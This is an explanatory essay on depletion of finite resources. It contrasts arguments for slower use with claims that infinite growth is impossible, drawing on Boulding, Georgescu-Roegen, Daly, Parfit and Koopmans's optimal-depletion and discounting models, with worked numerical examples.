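# Slower and Faster Depletion of Finite Resources, and the Confusion of Infinite with Exponential Growth

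## Stocks, flows and the two arguments about limits

The earth holds limited amounts of oil, coal and metal ore, and people often draw two conclusions from this. One is that everyone should use these resources slowly so that they last longer. The other is that capitalism must eventually fail because it needs endless growth, which a finite planet cannot supply. Most of the literature on these claims belongs to resource economics, which studies how fast to extract resources that run out, and ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the physical world and subject to its limits. People often make the two claims together, but they concern different quantities, and a person can accept either one without the other.

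### Stocks and flows

A stock is a fixed quantity that use reduces. Oil in the ground is a stock because nobody can later burn a barrel that someone burns this year. A flow is a quantity that arrives at some rate per year, such as sunlight. Heating water with today's sunlight does not reduce the amount available tomorrow, and leaving today's sunlight unused does not increase it.

In *Economics of the Coming Spaceship Earth*, the economist Kenneth Boulding (1966) compared the difference to that between a household's income and its capital. Farming, water power and a few solar machines use current energy income, while fossil fuels are "a capital stock of stored-up sunshine". He wrote that industrial societies had been spending that capital for two centuries, which let them use far more energy than their techniques could have drawn from current income.

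*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) defines the hard limit of a stock as the total amount that exists, and the hard limit of a flow, which it calls a "flux", as the maximum rate at which it arrives. The limit on oil therefore applies to all past and future use combined, while the limit on sunlight applies to use per year. The limit on sunlight is very high. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 10¹⁷ watts, while the world's machines run on about 10¹³ watts, some 80% of it from fossil fuels.

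Whether a resource is a stock or a flow depends on the time scale. Coal, oil, gas and peat form naturally, but Halloy and colleagues estimate that they built up at only about 10⁹ watts, so people now burn them roughly ten thousand times faster than they accumulated, and for any human purpose they are stocks. Fresh water can be either. Rain renews the world's supply much faster than people consume it, but a town that pumps a deep aquifer faster than it refills is using up a stock. Even sunlight is only temporarily a flow, because the sun is slowly exhausting its hydrogen, as an article on Resilience points out.

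A stock's static lifetime, the usual measure of how long it will last, is its size divided by current yearly use. A stock of 1,000 units used at 10 units a year has a static lifetime of 100 years. This calculation assumes that use stays at 10 units and that the 1,000 is right, and neither assumption is safe. Boulding reported that even optimists expected the easily available fossil fuels to run out "in a mere matter of centuries at present rates of use", and added that they would go faster if the rest of the world rose to American levels of power consumption. Estimates of the stock can also be misleading. Halloy and colleagues distinguish the total amount of a resource from its reserves, the part that people can get at in practice. A static lifetime calculated from reserves can lengthen when drilling improves, even though the ground holds no more oil.

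### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage each year. The amount added each year also rises, because the same percentage applies to a larger base. If the quantity starts at Q₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, after t years it is Q₀(1 + g)ᵗ, which is finite at every date but doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate when g is small, because ln 2 is about 0.69 and ln(1 + g) is close to g. Growth of 1% a year doubles a quantity in about 70 years, 2% in 35 and 7% in 10.

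The Las Vegas Sun opinion piece *Our growth too much for Earth* (2021) applies the rule to the American economy. Growing at 2.5% a year, it would double every 28 years and be 16 times as large after 112. An economy that instead added the same amount each year, 2.5% of its starting size, would be less than four times as large after 112 years. World output has grown at a similar rate to the first example. In *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) puts its average growth since 1820 at about 2.68% a year, which doubles output about every 26 years.

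Many things grow quickly without growing exponentially. In his lecture *People and Planet*, David Attenborough (2011) said that the world had almost seven billion people, up from about three billion fifty years earlier, and was adding nearly 80 million a year. Growing from three billion to seven billion in fifty years takes an average increase of about 1.7% a year, which gives a doubling time of some 41 years. But adding 80 million to seven billion is an increase of only about 1.1%, which gives a doubling time of around 60 years. The population was still rising, but the percentage had dropped, so a projection based on the earlier percentage would have been far too high.

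### Real GDP and throughput

Economists usually use "growth" to mean growth in real GDP, the market value of a year's final output, corrected for inflation. Throughput is the energy and materials that an economy takes in and discards each year, measured in joules and tonnes.

Real GDP can grow with almost no increase in resource use. Suppose an economy produces 100 loaves at $2 each and 10 haircuts at $20 each, so its GDP is $400. The next year, at the same prices, it produces 100 loaves and 15 haircuts. Real GDP has risen 25% to $500, but the economy has used no more flour and hardly any more of anything else. Resource use can also grow while output stays the same. To get 1 kilogram of copper from ore that is 1% copper, a mining company has to dig up and crush 100 kilograms of rock, as Halloy and colleagues note. If the ore is only 0.5% copper, it has to dig up and crush 200 kilograms to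 get the same kilogram of copper.

Boulding called gross national product, a close relative of GDP, "a rough measure" of throughput. He wanted someone to separate the part of the product that came from exhaustible resources from the part that came from renewable ones, and knew of nobody who had tried. He also thought people were wrong to treat more throughput as better. In what he called the cowboy economy of open plains, a large throughput looks like success. In the "spaceman" economy of a closed earth, people would judge success by the condition of what they have, including their own bodies and minds, and would count it a gain whenever they could maintain that condition with less production and consumption.

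Economists who defended growth also criticised the measure. In *The Risks of Growth*, Richard Zeckhauser (1973) argued that the total worth measuring is the value to people of everything they consume, including health, leisure and clean air. Gross national product leaves those out because they aren't traded on a market. It also includes spending on defence and commuting, which he regarded as costs of getting other things. So GDP growth doesn't show how much better off people are or how much more material they are using. Whether real GDP can in practice keep rising without increasing throughput is an empirical question that the definitions don't settle.

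### The two arguments in everyday form

The first argument is that resources are finite, so we will survive longer if we use them slowly. It has the appeal of household thrift, but it has a respectable opponent in Zeckhauser. He imagined a country with oil that costs nothing to extract and an expensive nuclear process to fall back on when the oil is gone. He compared the oil to a single shower of manna on a community that otherwise has to work for its food. He thought the community should eat the manna and the country should burn its oil. The parable makes a large assumption by giving the country a substitute from the start, but it shows that a resource's being finite does not by itself imply that we should use it slowly.

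The second argument is that capitalism must fail because it needs infinite growth and the planet is finite. The University of Helsinki's *Exponential growth* argues similarly that growth by a fixed percentage each year is exponential, that all exponential growth in the real world levels off because resources are limited, and that any economic model requiring constant growth is therefore doomed in the long run. This applies to capitalism only if capitalism requires constant growth, a premise that people who use the argument in conversation rarely defend. The climate activist Greta Thunberg also criticized the idea of endless growth when she spoke of "fairy-tales of eternal economic growth."

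### "A madman or an economist"

According to the joke, only madmen and economists believe that a finite world has room for endless exponential growth. People usually credit it to Boulding, himself an economist, and often add that he said it to the United States Congress. A reader made this attribution in *Sir David, Mad Men and Economists*, a letter to Resurgence & Ecologist objecting that the magazine had credited the line to Attenborough.

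In *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2019) summarised the search he had made for his website Quote Investigator. The earliest close match he knew of is dated "Fall 1973". He placed it before one from 8 October 1973, assuming that "Fall" came first. A third dates from 29 November 1973, the last day of the hearings in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Energy reorganization act of 1973* (1973), on a bill to set up a new federal energy research agency. The catalogue entry for the hearings lists economists among the witnesses without naming them. The line had already been circulating for at least seven weeks, so it cannot have begun at the hearing, whoever spoke it there. Boulding remains the most likely author, and O'Toole also found a partial match from him in 1953.

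The timing makes sense, because *The Limits to Growth*, a computer-modelling study for the Club of Rome, had appeared in 1972, and in the fall of 1973 the journal *Daedalus* published an issue called "The No-Growth Society", in which Zeckhauser complained that growth "now gets a bad press". As for why the joke is about economists, ASU News' *The myth of infinite growth on a finite planet* (2019) reports the historian Christopher Jones's view that economists had for centuries expected growth to end, partly because land was limited, until Robert Solow's mid-century model of growth left land out.

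Attenborough repeated the joke in the 2011 lecture and credited it to Boulding, whom he described as President Kennedy's environmental adviser. He dated the remark to forty-five years earlier. That would be 1966, the year of the spaceship essay, more than two years after Kennedy's death and seven years before the earliest close match O'Toole found. In Attenborough's version, the fool believes in "indefinite growth in anything physical, on a physically finite planet". The RSA's *Sir David Attenborough, broadcaster and naturalist* (2011), the host society's notice of the lecture, makes clear that he was talking about the number of people on earth.

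A year later, the RSA's *The understandable madness of economic growth* (2012) left out the words "in anything physical". It presented the line as Attenborough's own joke, without mentioning Boulding, and used it to criticize the pursuit of economic growth. By 2024 Smith was quoting it, again as Attenborough's, in the form "infinite growth in a finite environment". Smith replies that economic growth often means using fewer resources than before. That is a fair answer to the short version, which covers all growth, including growth in real GDP, but it does not address what Attenborough said in the lecture. His statement there was close to the ecological economist Herman Daly's claim that in a finite world "nothing physical can grow forever", whether people or goods. Daly treated nonphysical growth separately.

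### Where the two arguments part

Both arguments start from the premise that resources are finite. The first is about how fast people use a stock, and the second is about a rate that keeps rising.

An economy that burns the same amount of oil every year will still run out of oil, so the first argument applies to it, but the second does not because its oil use is not growing. An economy that runs entirely on sunlight depletes no stock of fuel, and using less light each day would not give its people extra years of energy. But they could not keep raising their energy use by a constant percentage, because they would eventually need more sunlight than arrives. The two arguments apply together only when yearly use of a stock is growing, and a static lifetime of 100 years then overstates how long the stock will last.

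The argument for slower use is advice, so it depends partly on what people should value. Its supporters have to show that slower use lengthens the time a population survives, given what else it could do with the resource, and that the added time is worth the leaner years. The argument about capitalism and growth is a prediction about an economic system. Its supporters have to show that a capitalist economy cannot do without growth, that the growth it needs is in throughput and not only in real GDP, and that the economy will still be capitalist when it reaches the physical limit.

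## How slower use makes a fixed stock last longer

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born mathematical economist and a founder of ecological economics, thought that slower use would prolong the survival of the human species. In his essay *The Entropy Law and the Economic Problem*, he let S be the earth's present stock of useful energy and materials, and r the average amount that people use up each year. The stock can last at most S/r years, which is its static lifetime. He expected industrial civilization to end when the stock runs out. Economic development brings that end closer by raising r.

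He then concluded that a society that builds a luxury such as a Cadillac uses up something it could have turned into a plough or a spade, and so builds the car "at the cost of decreasing the number of human lives in the future". The economist Gabriel Lozada quotes the passage at the start of *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-constrained Economic Growth* (2017), in which he tries to turn it into a working model.

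The Cadillac results in lost lives only if S is the true size of the stock and people cannot live without the resource. If the world ran out of gold, people would lose jewellery and some electronics, but they would not die. There must also be no substitute, or people would switch when the stock ran out. Whatever one generation saves must also keep until another generation wants it. Georgescu-Roegen stated this last assumption explicitly, saying he could safely ignore the slow degradation of S. That is reasonable for coal but wrong for grain in a barn or water in a hot reservoir.

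He anticipated the objection about substitutes by writing of "low entropy" instead of oil or copper. Entropy is a physical quantity that increases in every process that happens by itself. When coal burns, its energy spreads into the surroundings as heat, entropy rises, and that energy cannot run the same engine again. Fuels and rich ores are useful because they are low in entropy. A manufacturer can replace copper with aluminium, but, as Daly (1974) put it in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*, "There is no substitute for low entropy itself".

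This makes the resource essential almost by definition, but it also means counting sunlight, which is low in entropy too and arrives as a flow. Using up the earth's stock would therefore end industrial life only if people could not run industry on sunlight. Georgescu-Roegen thought it "beyond question" that industry would end long before the sun stopped shining. Lozada replies that this is open to question because it rests on pessimism about technology, not on a law of physics.

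### More years and more lives

Suppose all four assumptions hold and a community has 1,000 units of an essential resource. How long the resource lasts depends on how many people there are and how much each of them uses. How much human life it supports is a separate quantity, measured in person-years, so ten people living for a year make ten person-years.

| People | Units per person per year | Years until the stock runs out | Person-years |
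|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 |

If n people each use c units a year, a stock of S units lasts S/(nc) years. Multiplying by n gives S/c person-years, which doesn't depend on the size of the population. Halving the population therefore doubles how long the stock lasts but doesn't change the total person-years it supports. For example, a stock that supports 10 people for 100 years would support 5 people for 200 years, which is 1,000 person-years in either case. Halving what each person uses doubles both how long the stock lasts and the person-years it supports.

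Georgescu-Roegen saw that his argument applied to people as well as to cars. In his 1971 book *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process*, he wrote that, roughly speaking, every baby born now means one human life fewer later. The table is consistent with this, but it also shows that having fewer babies now doesn't increase the total number of lives, because each later life only replaces an earlier one. A Cadillac does reduce the total, because the resources it uses support nobody. If each person needs 1 unit a year and the car takes 70, the community loses one seventy-year life.

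The largest possible number of person-years is S divided by the least that one person can live on for a year. If that minimum is half a unit, the community can have at most 2,000 person-years, and only if everybody lives at the minimum throughout. The economist Tjalling Koopmans later showed why a planner might prefer a shorter and more comfortable survival.

People can sometimes use less without living worse. In *The Economics of the Steady State* (1974), Daly uses the term "maintenance efficiency" for the amount of physical wealth that a given throughput can maintain. A town that keeps 100 cars has to build ten a year if each lasts ten years, but only five if each lasts twenty. Daly adds that the laws of thermodynamics limit such improvements.

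Suppose that 2% of the remaining stock leaks out of storage every year. The stock then lasts about 55 years for ten people using 1 unit each, and about 80 years for five people using 1 unit each. The smaller group gets only about 400 person-years from the stock, against 550 for the larger one, because more of the resource leaks away over the longer period. Ten people using half a unit each also last about 80 years, which makes 800 person-years. Lower use per person still increases the total person-years, though by less than it would without the leak, but the leak means that a smaller population reduces the total.

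### The dispute over the steady state

A stock S used at a constant rate of r units a year lasts S/r years, which is finite for every r above zero. If a community with 1,000 units cuts its use from 10 a year to 1, the stock lasts a thousand years instead of a hundred, but it still runs out. Georgescu-Roegen raised this objection to a proposal by Daly, his former student.

Daly wanted a steady-state economy, in which population and physical wealth stay constant at some chosen level. Births would equal deaths and production would equal wear and tear, all at low rates, so that people live long and goods last. In *Energy and Economic Myths* (1975), Georgescu-Roegen called the steady state a "topical mirage". He agreed with environmentalists that growth cannot continue forever in a finite environment, but he thought they were wrong to infer that an economy without growth can. His own programme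 went beyond halting growth, with the world's population falling gradually to a number that organic farming could feed.

Daly had already accepted the arithmetic a year earlier, writing that a steady state does not imply "eternal life for the economic system". He described it as good stewardship, which would let the spaceship die of old age rather than of "the cancer of growthmania". He expected its throughput to rise in the long run as miners turned to poorer ores. If so, a steady state that depended on minerals would last less than S/r years, with r measured at the start. The two men therefore disagreed less about how long such an economy could last than about whether to recommend it.

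Georgescu-Roegen later argued that people could not escape depletion even by living on sunlight and recycling everything. *The Steady State and Ecological Salvation* (1977) attributes the appeal of a stationary world to the attraction "absence of change" has always had for scholars, and proposes a new law of thermodynamics to rule that world out. The law states, in effect, that a system that takes in energy but no matter cannot keep working at a constant rate forever, because some of its material always scatters beyond recovery. Physicists have not adopted it. Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, argued in 1999 that with enough energy people could recover scattered material from even very low-grade waste, and that the living world has been recycling its own materials on sunlight for billions of years.

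In the conference paper *The steady-state economy and peak oil* (2006), Daly gave an alternative definition of a steady-state economy that largely avoids the original objection. Under this definition, the economy keeps its throughput constant and within what the biosphere can regenerate and absorb. It relies on flows, so there is no fixed stock S to divide by the rate of use r. The objection still applies to any metal that the economy mines and fails to recover.

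### Use that declines forever

Constant use eventually exhausts a finite stock, but use that keeps falling may never do so. Suppose the community uses 10 units in the first year and 1% less each year after that (9.9 units, then 9.801, and so on). This endless series adds up to 10/0.01, or exactly 1,000 units, which is the whole stock. The community therefore gets ever closer to using up its stock but never does. Each year it takes 1% of what is left, so the static lifetime is 100 years at the start and still 100 years a millennium later.

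If yearly use starts at r and falls by a fraction d each year, total use adds up to r/d, so a stock of size S lasts indefinitely only if d is at least r/S. A community that started with 1,000 units, used 10 in the first year and then cut its use by 0.5% a year would be on course to use 2,000 units, so its stock would run out after about 138 years.

But people cannot live on an amount that shrinks toward nothing. After 69 years of 1% cuts, yearly use drops below 5 units. If ten people need half a unit each per year, their subsistence rate is 5 units a year, and they have to stop cutting there. About 500 units remain, enough for another 100 years, so the stock lasts about 169 years in all. It would have lasted 200 if they had used 5 units a year from the beginning. With a subsistence rate of m units a year, no schedule can make a stock of S units last more than S/m years.

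If the population also fell by 1% a year, each person could go on using a full unit, but a population of eight billion would be down to one person after about 2,270 years. Georgescu-Roegen allowed for this in his 1975 essay, writing that even a declining state cannot last forever unless it converges on annihilation.

Growth theorists used the endless series more hopefully. If machines could make up for the missing resource, an economy might produce the same output every year from ever smaller amounts of it. In another essay, *How long can neoclassical economists ignore the contributions of Georgescu-Roegen?*, Daly quotes Georgescu-Roegen's answer that making more machines also uses up resources, so trying to get by on less could quickly exhaust the stock. How far investment can replace a resource is a separate question, but without some replacement, even an endless supply of ever smaller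 amounts would not necessarily sustain life forever.

### Lozada's entropy budget

Lozada asked whether Georgescu-Roegen's idea makes physical sense, since "a stock of low entropy" does not quite describe what people use up. In his version, the limited quantity is the amount by which entropy can still increase. The solar system will eventually reach a "heat death", in which everything is at the temperature of the radiation that fills space, now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and no further large-scale physical process is possible. The difference between entropy today and entropy then is fixed, and natural processes use up part of it every year. If human activity uses up more, heat death comes sooner.

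If H is the whole budget, N the natural yearly increase and h the yearly increase that people cause, the time left at constant rates is H/(N + h). Georgescu-Roegen's S/r has the same form, with N set to zero because he ignored natural degradation.

Lozada lets the rates vary and imagines a planner who cares about both how long the solar system remains active and how well people live until the end. Consumption makes people better off but may bring the end forward. The best plan balances the two, so that the benefit of one more unit of consumption, divided by the entropy it adds, rises each year at the discount rate. This rate is the percentage by which the planner values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. When what people consume also comes from an ordinary fixed stock such as oil, the entropy limit has the same effect as a smaller stock, and people should use less of it at every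 date. Private firms would ignore the entropy limit because they do not care how long society lives, so the planner would have to tax them for the entropy they add.

So the idea is coherent if more consumption speeds up the rise in entropy. Lozada points out that nobody can rule out the opposite in advance.

He then asks whether the limit matters in practice, using estimates by Tomas Kåberger and Bengt Månsson from 2001. Natural processes on earth produce entropy at about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts per kelvin, some 15,000 times the roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ watts per kelvin added by the world's commercial energy use, which was then about 10¹³ watts. With those figures in the formula, halving human energy use would lengthen the time left by about one part in 30,000. Lozada's entropy budget includes some or all of the sun, which makes the human share even smaller. Changes in the sun may also make the earth uninhabitable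 well before the heat death, in which case saving entropy would gain no time. He leaves the exact size of the effect open, but on present evidence he considers it negligible.

This rules out the broadest form of the Cadillac argument, that every luxury shortens the life of the species by using up low entropy in general. But particular resources can still run out. A country could burn all its oil within a century and hardly affect the solar system's entropy budget. A resource with no substitute still lasts only S/r, and metal used for Cadillacs is still unavailable for ploughs.

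### For whom slower use is better

People who ration water on a lifeboat benefit from it themselves. Ten survivors with 100 litres can each drink a litre a day for ten days or half a litre a day for twenty, and drinking less today may keep them alive next week. When a stock lasts for centuries, the people who use less die long before the saving matters. The benefit goes to people who do not exist yet, and the decision to save affects which people will exist.

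The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with a case he called Depletion. A community must choose whether to conserve or deplete certain resources. If it depletes them, people live slightly better for a long time, then much worse for many centuries, than they would have under conservation. The policy also changes the details of everyday life, including whom people meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. After enough generations, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.

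If these later people have hard lives that are still worth living, they cannot complain that depletion made them worse off, because under conservation they would never have been born. Yet most people feel that the community did something wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Parfit himself compared the outcomes without asking whether any particular person was harmed. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. By this principle, depletion is the worse choice in his case, but the principle does not cover the table above, where doubling each person's use cuts the total from 1,000 person-years to 500. Parfit looked for a principle that would also cover different numbers of people and admitted that he had not found one.

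Georgescu-Roegen's complaint about the Cadillac depends on that missing principle, because he objected to a loss in the number of lives. Someone who thinks that each additional good life makes the world better will agree with him. The philosopher Jan Narveson held instead that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people, so on his view the 500 missing person-years are no loss to anybody. Someone who accepts this view can still object to the suffering of whoever is alive when the stock runs out.

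Other philosophers tried to show that the later people could still have a complaint. James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate a person's rights even if it leaves that person better off overall. If everyone has a right to a fair share of the earth's resources, a community that uses up later people's shares wrongs them, even though they owe their existence to its policy. Parfit replied to arguments of this kind that people who are glad to be alive might well waive the right. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), David Boonin found fault with every proposed solution and argued that we should accept the conclusion most people resist, that choosing depletion in such a case is not wrong.

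The problem is less severe when the stock will run out sooner. In the example of ten people using 2 units each, the stock runs out after 50 years. A child alive when they choose that rate would be middle-aged by then, and would be better off if the adults used less.

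## Why the slowest survivable rate is not always the best

Suppose a community has 1,000 units of an essential resource, and its whole population needs at least 1 unit a year to survive. At that rate it can last 1,000 years, with every generation on the edge of starvation. It could instead use 2 units a year and last 500 years, with people living above subsistence. The static lifetime measures how long the resource lasts under each option, but not which option is better.

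Tjalling Koopmans proposed a way to compare them in 1973, and *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* (Koopmans, 1974) proved that it works. He assumed that the population stays constant until the resource runs out and that everyone then dies. He also assumed that extraction costs nothing, people consume the resource directly, and no substitute ever appears. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) wrote "I hold no brief for the realism of this model" and left it to natural scientists and engineers to find out whether any essential resource could run out in less than geological time.

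### The best constant rate

Koopmans wrote R for the stock, r for yearly use and v(r) for the community's well-being in a year. Well-being rises with use, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, since people use the first units above subsistence for what they need most. He set v to zero at the subsistence rate.

At a constant rate r, the stock lasts R/r years, so the community's total well-being is R·v(r)/r. R is fixed, so the best rate gives the most well-being per unit of resource. Setting the derivative to zero gives v(r) = r·v′(r), where v′(r) is the extra well-being from one more unit of yearly use.

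Using a resource faster means fewer years but better ones. Raising yearly use by 1% shortens survival by about 1%, so the increase is worthwhile if well-being in each remaining year rises by more than 1%. This happens near subsistence, where well-being is close to zero and even a small gain is a large percentage, but not at high rates of use. The best rate is the one at which the two percentages are equal, and under Koopmans's assumptions it is always above subsistence.

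For example, let v(r) = √(r − 1). Then v′(r) = 1/(2√(r − 1)), and the condition becomes r − 1 = r/2, so the best rate is 2 units a year.

| Units used per year | Years of survival | Well-being per year | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 667 | 0.71 | 471 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 4 | 250 | 1.73 | 433 |

At 1.5 units, using 1% more raises yearly well-being by about 1.5%, so the community should speed up. At 4 units, the gain is only about 0.67%, so the community should slow down. Total well-being changes little near the best rate. Using 1.5 units instead of 2 lowers it by about 6% but makes the resource last another 167 years, so someone with even a mild preference for a longer future might choose the slower rate.

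Use should also be the same every year. If one year had 3 units and another had 1, moving a unit from the richer year to the poorer one would add more well-being than it took away.

### How good life is at subsistence

A thousand years at subsistence scores zero in the table only because Koopmans set well-being at subsistence to zero. The choice of zero point matters because the plans differ in length. Adding 0.5 to every year's well-being would raise the totals of longer plans by more, whereas it would raise every total by the same amount if the plans were equally long.

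Suppose life at subsistence is worth 0.5 a year, so that v(r) = √(r − 1) + 0.5. The best rate falls to about 1.38 units, and the community survives for about 724 years. If life at subsistence is worth −0.5 instead, the best rate is about 3.62 units, and the community survives for about 276 years. The two cases differ only in the value of life at subsistence, since the stock and the amount that each extra unit adds to people's lives are the same in both.

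Koopmans said he placed the zero point "somewhat arbitrarily", but he gave a reason in a note to the lecture. If the zero point were above subsistence, a planner would sometimes prefer to phase out human life even though people could keep surviving. In the example with −0.5, life has negative value whenever use is below 1.25 units. The planner would therefore prefer a community with no stock to die out, even if it could live indefinitely on a flow of 1.1 units a year. Someone who thinks life on the edge of starvation is worse than no life might accept this, but then they should also want the community with the stock to use it faster.

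Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, do accept it. Their planner counts a generation as a gain only if its members' well-being is above a critical level, which can be higher than the point at which a life is worth living to the person who has it. In their simplest case, the generations share a stock of 150 units, and a generation that consumes c units adds ln c to the total, so the critical amount is 1 unit. With equal shares, the total for N generations is N·ln(150/N), which is largest when N is 150/e, or about 55. Each generation then gets about 2.7 units.

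Halving the critical amount would double the best number of generations. If there were no critical level, and any positive consumption made life worth living, it would always be better to have more generations, each consuming less. Nakano and Nishimura regard this as a version over time of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very good ones. To avoid it, they recommend "altruistic termination" when the alternative is a long future below the critical level. But many of the people who would then never exist could have had lives they were glad to have, so termination is not obviously altruistic.

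The value placed on what happens after depletion also matters when nobody knows the size of the stock. Uncertainty can make faster use the best plan, even for a cautious planner. *Uncertainty and Natural Resources* (Emmerling, 2015) gives an example with two periods. If the stock is certain to be 2 units, the best plan is to use 1 in each period. If the stock is equally likely to be 0 or 4 units, the best plan is to use 2 in the first period. Nothing the planner does will help if the stock is 0, so the plan should suit a stock of 4.

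If the stock is either 2 or 10, the planner can use less than 2 in the first period and be sure of having something left, or use 5 and risk running out. Emmerling finds that the better choice depends on how steeply well-being falls as use approaches zero. A planner who thought running out was infinitely bad would never take the risk. He also finds that when the number of periods is infinite, risk aversion is enough to justify slower use. He gives running out a finite value because an expensive substitute could usually replace the resource. An essential resource has no such substitute, so a finite value would have to depend on a judgement about how bad extinction is.

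### Discounting brings the end closer

Koopmans also considered a planner who discounts later well-being at a rate ρ, so that well-being t years from now gets a weight of e^(−ρt). At 1% a year, a good year of life a century from now counts for about 37% as much as one today.

To find the best path, Koopmans first fixed the date T at which the resource runs out. On the best path to that date, the planner can't gain by moving a unit from one year to another, so the discounted benefit of an extra unit, e^(−ρt)·v′(r_t), must be the same at every date. The undiscounted benefit must therefore grow at the rate ρ, so use must fall over time.

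He then let T vary. Delaying the end adds well-being at the rate v(r_T), but it takes resources from earlier people at the rate r_T, and each unit would have added v′(r_T) to their well-being. The delay is worthwhile as long as v(r_T) is greater than r_T·v′(r_T), so the end should come when use has fallen to the rate at which the two are equal. This is the same rate the community would have used throughout without discounting, because the discount applies equally to the gain and the loss from the delay.

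In the example that final rate is 2, and the condition on earlier use gives r_t = 1 + e^(2ρ(T − t)). Use over the whole period has to add up to the stock, so

T + (e^(2ρT) − 1)/(2ρ) = 1,000.

At a discount rate of 1%, this gives T ≈ 144.8 years. To check, e^(2.896) is about 18.1, so the second term is 50 × 17.1, or 855, and adding 145 gives 1,000. Use starts at 19.1 units a year and totals about 18.9 units in the first year. It falls to 7.7 units a year after 50 years, 3.5 after a century, and 2 at the end.

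| Discount rate | Use at the start | Years of survival | Total well-being, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 396 | 486 |
| 1% | 19.1 | 145 | 325 |
| 3% | 58 | 67 | 218 |

For a planner who discounts at 1%, the 145-year path is about twice as good as steady use of 2 units, with a discounted total of 201 compared with 99. Without discounting, the 145-year path is about a third worse than steady use.

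Later generations would also keep to the plan. People alive in year 50 who discounted at 1% from their own date would choose to continue it. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, pointed out that this requires a constant rate. If each generation discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later years, it would want its successors to be patient, but they would be as impatient as it was.

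In models where people save by building machines, discounting makes later generations less rich than they could have been. Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." With an essential resource, discounting determines whether later generations exist. The last people alive on the 145-year path still get their 2 units a year, but the people who would have lived in the following 355 years are never born.

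### Whether later lives should count for less

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that when people live can't affect the value of their happiness. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, should therefore care as much about posterity as about people alive now. Sidgwick made one exception, for our greater uncertainty about how our actions will affect later people and whether they will exist (the passage is in Quotewise's *Henry Sidgwick*). Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination".

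One argument for discounting is that treating all generations equally requires too much of the present one. This argument is weak in Koopmans's example, because the stock doesn't grow when people leave it alone and, without discounting, everyone who lives gets the same 2 units. It is stronger when savings earn interest, because a planner who doesn't discount may then keep asking poorer generations to give up income for richer ones. Under Ramsey's rule for saving, which used no discounting, a family with an income of £500 would save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

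Koopmans thought it was a mistake to settle the discount rate "a priori and in the abstract". He wanted people to see what a rate would lead them to do in particular circumstances before they accepted it. Someone following that approach could reject both a zero rate, because of Ramsey's savings figures, and a 1% rate, because of the 145-year path.

The risk of extinction from other causes is a better reason for faster use, because it doesn't require anyone to care less about later people. If there is a constant chance h each year that a comet, an epidemic or a war kills everyone, the chance that the community is still alive after t years, if the stock has lasted, is e^(−ht). Its expected total well-being is therefore the sum of e^(−ht)·v(r_t) over the years until the stock runs out, which is Koopmans's discounted total with h in place of ρ. A planner who cares equally about everyone who will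 ever live, but believes that the chance of extinction is 1% a year, should choose the 145-year path. This is close to the exception Sidgwick made. Ramsey said that his most serious omission was the possibility of wars and earthquakes, but he was worried that they would destroy savings.

A community that uses 2 units a year and faces a 1% yearly risk of destruction from other causes would survive for about 99 years on average, because one of those causes would probably destroy it long before the stock ran out. Cutting use to the subsistence rate would add only about eight months to that average, and people would have to live at subsistence the whole time.

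But a risk of 1% a year is very high, implying a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted well-being at 0.1% a year to allow for possible extinction, which implies a chance of just under 10% per century. At that rate, the best survival time in the example falls only from 500 years to 396. The risk also has to stay constant to work exactly like a discount rate. If most of the danger is in the next hundred years, a planner should give less weight to everything after that, but has no reason to keep reducing the weight from one safe century to the next.

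The chance that a substitute will be found can be a reason to use a resource faster or slower. Koopmans describes a 1974 model by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in which a substitute may arrive at an unknown date. In one version, the new technology makes the old capital worthless, and until it arrives the uncertainty has the same effect as a higher discount rate, which favors using the resource sooner. But if people will die without the resource, they also have a reason to make it last until the substitute comes.

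Suppose in the example that a substitute has a 0.1% chance of arriving each year, and that its arrival would be worth 500 units of well-being, as much as the whole stock can provide. Because the substitute would make any remaining stock unnecessary, its chance of arriving adds 0.1% to the discount rate. But each year of survival also gives people another chance to receive the substitute, worth 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units. Together, these two effects lengthen the best survival time from 500 years to about 581, whereas a 0.1% chance of extinction shortened it to 396.

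### Total, average and survival-first views

Koopmans's theorem gives the best path for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. Someone who cares about average well-being would rank the paths differently. Average well-being per year is zero at the subsistence rate, 1 when the community uses 2 units a year, 1.73 when it uses 4, and about 2.25 on the 145-year path. It would be highest, at about 32, if the community used its whole stock of 1,000 units in a single year.

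Averaging over whole lives avoids this result, because people who die after one year lose the rest of their lives. But if everyone were born together and could live for seventy years, the best average would come from using about 14 units a year for seventy years and having no children. Adding more people does not in itself raise an average, so maximizing it gives no reason to leave anything for another generation unless that generation would raise the average.

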